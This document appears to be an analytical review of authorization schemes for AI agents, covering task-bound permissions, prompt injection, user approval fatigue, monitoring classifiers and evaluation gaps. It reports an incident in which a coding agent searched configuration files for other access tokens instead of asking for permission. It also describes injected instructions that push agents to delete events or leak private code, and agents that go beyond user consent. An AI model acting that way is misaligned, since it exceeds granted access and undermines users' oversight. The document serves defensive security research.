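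A task can also include conditions. The user could have asked for the payment to be made only if the balance was over 1,000 dollars. Chase would then check the balance too, and even a payment of exactly 100 dollars would fail the check if the balance was 400 dollars.

Sharma and colleagues write that PAuth leaves no permission behind after the task. But the check they describe doesn't record whether the agent has already made a call, so a second transfer of 100 dollars to Bob would apparently match the same slice. In the Citi example, the agent could read the balance again after paying, receive an envelope for 300 dollars and pay another 75. A server could prevent this by letting the agent use each slice only as many times as the task requires.

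### Results on AuthBench

Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench, to test PAuth. (Yan and colleagues published a separate benchmark with the same name in 2026.) They started with AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and added a fifth, in which an agent shops at an online store and pays through a bank. AuthBench has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. The researchers don't mention testing repeated payments.

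PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, where "blocked" means the server would prompt the user. The results were the same in AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a separate program for running agents, where the servers exchanged envelopes over a network. An OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed any call that changed only the amount or recipient.

The perfect acceptance rate depends on the tasks' wording. With the original AgentDojo wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100. The other 29 left out details or told the agent to find them elsewhere. For example, one asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details from a message. The researchers rewrote it to include the colleague's name and email address and the channels she should join.

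Under PAuth, an agent should make similar changes to a task before submitting it, and the user must then confirm the new wording, with the added details highlighted. These changes bring back some of the danger PAuth is meant to remove. The agent looks up the added details, so a prompt injection could make it insert an attacker's address, leaving the user's check as the only protection.

There is also less evidence about calls that depend on another service than the totals suggest. The shopping group, which the researchers added to test such calls, accounts for 104 of the adversarial calls but has only five tasks.

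It is also unclear how well PAuth handles text that an agent can word freely. In one task, where a user asks for a 10-dollar refund to a friend, the bank's slice requires the subject "Refund" and a particular date, although the user specified neither. An agent that wrote "Repayment" would apparently fail the check. The researchers replayed a correct run of each task before trying the adversarial calls, so the results may not show how often live agents would trigger unnecessary questions.

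### What PAuth takes on trust

PAuth needs clear instructions to work. If a user writes "send Bob and Ana 100 dollars", the server has to decide whether that means 100 dollars each or in total. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since an OAuth scope is too broad even for an instruction as clear as "transfer exactly \$100 to Bob", which is a fair criticism of OAuth.

The server's language model must also translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main test and three other models on parts of the benchmark. They found no incorrect translations, and two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand. They argue that an error would usually block a legitimate call rather than allow an attack, because a wrong slice is unlikely to match the attacker's chosen amount and recipient by chance.

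That argument is convincing for random errors and for attackers who can't influence the task. It is weaker when the agent and the server misread an instruction the same way. If both took the request about Bob and Ana to mean 100 dollars each, the bank would approve 200 dollars without asking.

PAuth also needs the servers to cooperate. If Citi doesn't sign the balance, Chase can't verify the amount. Each server must report its own data truthfully and run a language model for every task, which cost \$0.002 to \$0.038 in the test. For less sensitive websites, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that performs the checks and holds the user's OAuth tokens. The website then needs no changes, but the user has to trust the intermediary.

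The approach also reduces privacy. Every participating server receives the text of the task, so Chase can work out the Citi balance from a payment described as a quarter of that balance. In the researchers' implementation, the task goes to every connected server, so a calendar connected to the same agent would receive the credit card instruction even though it has no part in the payment.

### Whether narrower scopes could be enough

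Sharma and colleagues argue that making OAuth scopes finer can never solve the problem. A bank would need a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient, or would have to divide amounts into ranges, such as transfers of up to 500 dollars. This is a good argument against scopes that a bank defines in advance, but it doesn't apply to RFC 9396 or Progent, which let a permission specify any amount and recipient without a predefined list.

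Sharma and colleagues' stronger argument is that some values don't exist yet when the user gives permission. Nobody can write 100 dollars into a permission before learning that a quarter of the Citi balance is 100 dollars. With RFC 9396, the agent would have to read the balance and then ask for consent to the payment. They overstate the problem when they say this amounts to confirming every call. One request can contain several operations, so the user needs to consent again only for values that become known later.

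A permission can also change during a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Progent first lets an agent send Slack messages to anyone, then narrows the rule to "alice" after the agent learns that this is the user's Slack name. Progent could likewise limit a payment to 100 dollars after the agent reads the Citi balance. But PAuth has a substantial advantage for payments, because Chase can verify Citi's signature and do the division itself, whereas Progent would rely on a language model to propose the right amount.

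For open-ended tasks, resource permissions are more practical because nobody has to predict the exact calls. In the same example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to Slack. A server can't derive those calls from the user's instruction or predict the wording of the summary. PAuth would have to prompt the user about the post or have the agent rewrite the task.

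With resource permissions, the user could let the agent read recent emails and post to one Slack channel, and leave the wording to the agent. But the agent could then post something the user didn't want. Sharma and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control, because a $500 spending limit doesn't mean an agent asked to pay $100 may pay $499. A user could let an agent read her June bank transactions while it works out what she owes Bob, then sign a separate instruction for the exact transfer.

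## Who grants permissions, and for how long

A user who signs an instruction for one exact transfer has decided precisely what the agent may do. Most grants are less deliberate, but an enforcement point enforces a grant the same way however carefully it was made.

### Where a grant comes from

In the dashboard of Sharma and Grossman's AC4A, a user can build a permission by hand. To let an agent add an event on 29 June 2026, she picks Year, Month and Day from the calendar's tree, enters a value for each, and selects the create action. She can also describe what she wants in ordinary language, and a language model turns this into a formal permission, which she can correct before it takes effect.

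The description saves her from learning the tree, but she still has to check the result. Suppose she writes, "let the agent move my dentist's appointment on 29 June". A correct translation is permission to write that day's events, which under AC4A's usual convention also lets the agent delete them all. She didn't mention deletion, so she will notice this only if she knows the convention.

A grant can also come from the agent's plan, as in MiniScope, but the plan may require more access than the job does. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent that has to prepare a report. It could process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission requested for it, but a user who sees only that plan can't tell that the first would do the job with less access.

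They suggest that the agent first look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies:

A(π) ⊆ G

Here A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the current grant. The agent would ask for more access only if it found no such plan. Because an agent often has to explore before it can plan, Zhou and Zhang also suggest authorizing limited exploration first. In the calendar task, the user would let the agent read the June calendar, then decide whether to let it add an event once it had found a free day.

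The fourth source is a prediction of what the user would choose, based on earlier choices.

| Source | What drafts the permission | What can go wrong | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | the user | mistakes and tiredness | decides everything |
| Description | a language model | ambiguous wording | checks the draft |
| Agent's plan | the agent, then a solver or model | an unnecessary or injected step | approves additions |
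| Prediction | a model that has seen past choices | an unusual situation, or past over-sharing | decides the uncertain cases |

### Four responses to a refusal

Sharma and Grossman expect AC4A to refuse calls regularly, because users won't foresee every permission an agent needs. They offer four modes for handling these refusals. The table shows how each might work when an agent that can only read the June calendar tries to add an event on June 29.

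| Mode | What happens | Who decides on the new permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | the agent tells the user which access it lacks | the user, who sets up the permission |
| Skip | the agent suggests a way round, such as listing free times for the user, or asks how to proceed | nobody, unless the user steps in |
| Infer | a language model drafts the permission and waits for approval | the user, starting from the model's draft |
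| YOLO | a language model drafts the permission and activates it, and the agent retries | the model |

In the Ask, Skip and Infer modes, a person decides whether to grant a permission. AC4A sets the mode through the agent's instructions. A compromised agent could ignore those instructions, but it still couldn't grant itself a permission in these three modes.

Skip has a different risk, which is that an agent looking for a workaround may find a bad one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, hit an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. AC4A would check each call in a workaround like any other, so Skip is more dangerous when the grant is broad.

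Infer is weaker than Ask because a prompt injection could influence the draft. If an invitation contained an instruction to clear July, the model might add write permission for July to the request, and the user would have to spot it. In YOLO mode, nobody would see the extra permission until someone read the log. Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO isn't secure, and suggest it for experiments or for cases where an audit afterwards is enough.

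### Policies written from trusted context

Conseca is designed to keep injected text out of this process. According to Zhou and Zhang, it derives the policy for a task from context designated as trusted. In a calendar, the user's request could be trusted and the text of invitations excluded, so an invitation with a hidden instruction to delete July's events would not affect the policy. For the same reason, ceLLMate limits the input to the model that selects its policies.

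A model still has to turn the trusted context into the right policy. Zhu and colleagues criticise this general approach, without naming Conseca. They argue that a separate model can hallucinate or be compromised by an attack designed for it, and that telling it to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will. An ambiguous request, such as the earlier one to find room for a meeting, can be enough to produce the wrong policy.

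Excluding all untrusted text also removes information the agent may need. Zhou and Zhang would instead specify which decisions each source may influence. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to her contact at a partner company. The agent can take the contact's name, Alice, from a trusted directory, because this only fills in a detail of the existing grant. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would widen the grant, so someone with the authority to do that must approve it first.

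### How carefully people approve

All of these arrangements rely on the user's attention at some point. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

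An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a moderate bias in the set-up to reverse.

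In both auto mode and YOLO, a model makes the decision, but auto mode's model judges individual actions instead of adding permissions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the data that tools return. This makes it less likely that the agent's arguments, or text the agent has read, will sway the model toward approving an action.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate. In the misses, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a code repository.

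Asking less often might preserve the user's attention. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found confirmation rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's persona. They consider this an improvement on confirming each method separately. The simulation can estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt someone, but testing whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions would require real users.

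### Predicting the user's choice

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could learn to make data-sharing decisions for the user. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for purposes such as travel, banking and health. The possible answers were always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

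People tended to share too much. They agreed to share data a task didn't need about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

The predictor combines two methods. OpenAI's o3-mini reads a person's past decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems, adds likely answers based on people who made similar choices. Wu and colleagues tested the combination on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using different questions for training and testing.

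| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions predicted correctly | 85.1% |
| Refusals that the predictor would have granted | 15.2% |
| Approvals that the predictor would have refused | 14.8% |
| Accuracy on the 25.9% of decisions with the highest confidence | 94.4% |
| Accuracy with no past decisions from the person | 66.9% |

Participants agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so always predicting agreement would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor is much more accurate than that once it has some history for a user. For a new user it is slightly less accurate, although always predicting agreement would get every refusal wrong.

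The test was also easier than real use because Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers. For data the tasks needed, less than half of all answers were "always" or "never". In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again, and predictions may be least reliable for these answers. If the predictor handled only its high-confidence cases, the user would still have to decide the other 74.1%.

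A more basic problem is that people choose to share too much, so even a predictor that learned their choices perfectly would share too much. The study also covered only predictions about access to data, not about whether someone would let an agent delete an event or make a payment.

### How long a permission lasts

Suppose a user grants an agent permission to write to her calendar events for 29 June so that it can move her dentist's appointment. She can remove the permission at any time in AC4A's dashboard, but she has to remember to do it. Until she removes it, the agent could also delete the lunch she has scheduled that day.

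| Duration | What the agent can do after moving the appointment | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | nothing more to that day's events | a new prompt for every change |
| Session | change or delete that day's other events until the session ends | one prompt per session |
| Permanent | the same, until she withdraws the permission | one prompt, and remembering to withdraw it |

A single-use permission limits how many changes the agent makes, but not which ones. If the permission covers all writing, an injected instruction could make the agent delete the lunch instead of moving the dentist's appointment. Treating deletion as a separate action from writing would prevent this, as would limiting the permission to the dentist's appointment.

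People who tire of prompts tend to choose long durations. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Tying permissions to a task, as OpenFGA does, is a reasonable compromise because the user answers once and the access ends when the task does. Zhou and Zhang likewise suggest reusing an approval for related calls while its conditions still hold.

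It can be hard to tell when an agent has used up a single-use permission. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two others. If each may buy one item, they can buy two in total without either exceeding its limit. The system can prevent this by reserving the purchase for one agent before it sends the order.

A timeout causes a similar problem, because the shop may have processed an order without confirming it. Ordinary software repeats the order with the same identifier, so that the shop can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead order from another shop, which would have no record of the first order. Zhou and Zhang would therefore treat the permission as possibly used until the system determines whether the first order went through.

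Withdrawing a permission prevents future reads, but the agent may still have what it has already read. It can also stop the agent from retrying a request, but it doesn't cancel one that the service has already accepted. If the agent has emailed the user's June appointments to an outsider, revoking its access can't retrieve them. Making a permission short-lived is therefore more valuable than making it easy to revoke, at least for permissions that can do harm quickly.

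### Charging an agent for the access it holds

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, lets an agent borrow permissions for a limited time and charges it for holding them. The agent's planner, which chooses its actions, can take the prices into account. A 2004 report by the advisory group JASON had already proposed that people spend tokens to read sensitive documents. Keeping a budget adds to a person's work, but a planner can compare prices before every action.

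The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most the agent can borrow without a policy change. A ceiling always forbids dangerous combinations. In the main example, one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. The ceiling also counts permissions the agent has already returned, because the agent may remember what it read.

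Each borrowed permission has a time limit. With weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the agent can keep a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. It can return either one early to save money. While it holds them, its budget pays this amount per minute, minus a steady refill:

ρ = s · Σ h · w, summed over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the permission's weight, and h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the nearest forbidden combination already present in the session. s is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are.

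Suppose a coding agent has read untrusted text and must fix a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a second element of the forbidden combination, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

| Strategy | Time with write access | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, add write access for 6 more, then return both | 6 minutes | 93 units |
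| Borrow both for 20 minutes at the start | 20 minutes | 240 units |

The first total includes a small penalty for making a second request. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, and Parkinson and colleagues say they aren't an empirical result. It is not yet known whether a real planner would choose the strategy with the lower total. The earlier results with privilege labels are encouraging but mixed.

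The budget limits access even if the planner ignores the prices. If e is the total weight of the borrowed permissions at any moment, b the budget at the start, r the refill per minute and Δ any extra budget the owner approves, then over t minutes:

∫ e dt ≤ b + r·t + Δ

The example's budget starts full at 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, so the limit for one hour is 900 units without extra approval. That would allow at most 300 minutes of write access in total across all resources. This limit holds only if every route to those resources passes through the component that issues the permissions.

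It also limits exposure rather than harm, because an agent can delete a day's events in a few seconds. In a second simulated task, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The budget limits how many repositories the agent can read, but only the ceiling stops it from publishing what it has read.

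The ceiling will sometimes block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception. An injected agent could also deliberately use up the whole budget, making the user's next task wait.

### How to judge these systems

A useful evaluation would measure how many attacks the system blocks, how often it refuses legitimate calls, how many prompts each task causes and how much delay it adds. The evaluations of the systems in this section cover different measures from this list.

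| | Attacks or dangerous actions blocked | Legitimate actions refused | Prompts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | demonstrations only | no rate reported | not counted | not measured |
| MiniScope | not one of its three measures | not one of its three measures | 18–60% confirmation rate, simulated | 1–7% |
| Wu and colleagues' predictor | no attacks tested | 14.8% of approvals | user decides 74.1% of cases at the high-confidence setting | no deployed system to time |
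| Claude Code's auto mode | 89% of dangerous commands in the tester study | 0.4% of ordinary calls | no count per task | no figure given |

Elastic least privilege has no results yet for any of the four.

Some systems, such as PAuth, block a call by asking the user about it, so "blocked" needs a careful definition. If users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a system that turned every attack into a prompt would stop only about one in seven attacks. PAuth's questions are easier to answer than one about a shell command, so it could stop a much larger share, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test PAuth with users.

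A study should report correct and false refusals separately, because they look the same to someone waiting for a result. It should also count how many tasks the agent finishes.

Evaluations should measure permission prompts and delay per task, because small rates add up. If 0.4% of ordinary calls are mistakenly blocked, an agent that makes 250 of them will be blocked once on average. Delay should include the time a person takes to answer. MiniScope itself adds negligible delay, but a task can wait an hour for approval if the user is at lunch.

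Counting blocked attacks also gives an incomplete picture of safety, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible. An agent with permanent write access to a whole calendar might pass a test by moving one appointment correctly, yet still be able to delete everything the next day. Parkinson and colleagues propose multiplying the weight of an agent's extra permissions by how long it holds them, which would distinguish a six-minute permission from a year-long one.

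They also propose studies in which owners receive malicious requests, either as individual prompts or in a group with an explanation. The studies would measure how often owners approve the requests and how long each decision takes.
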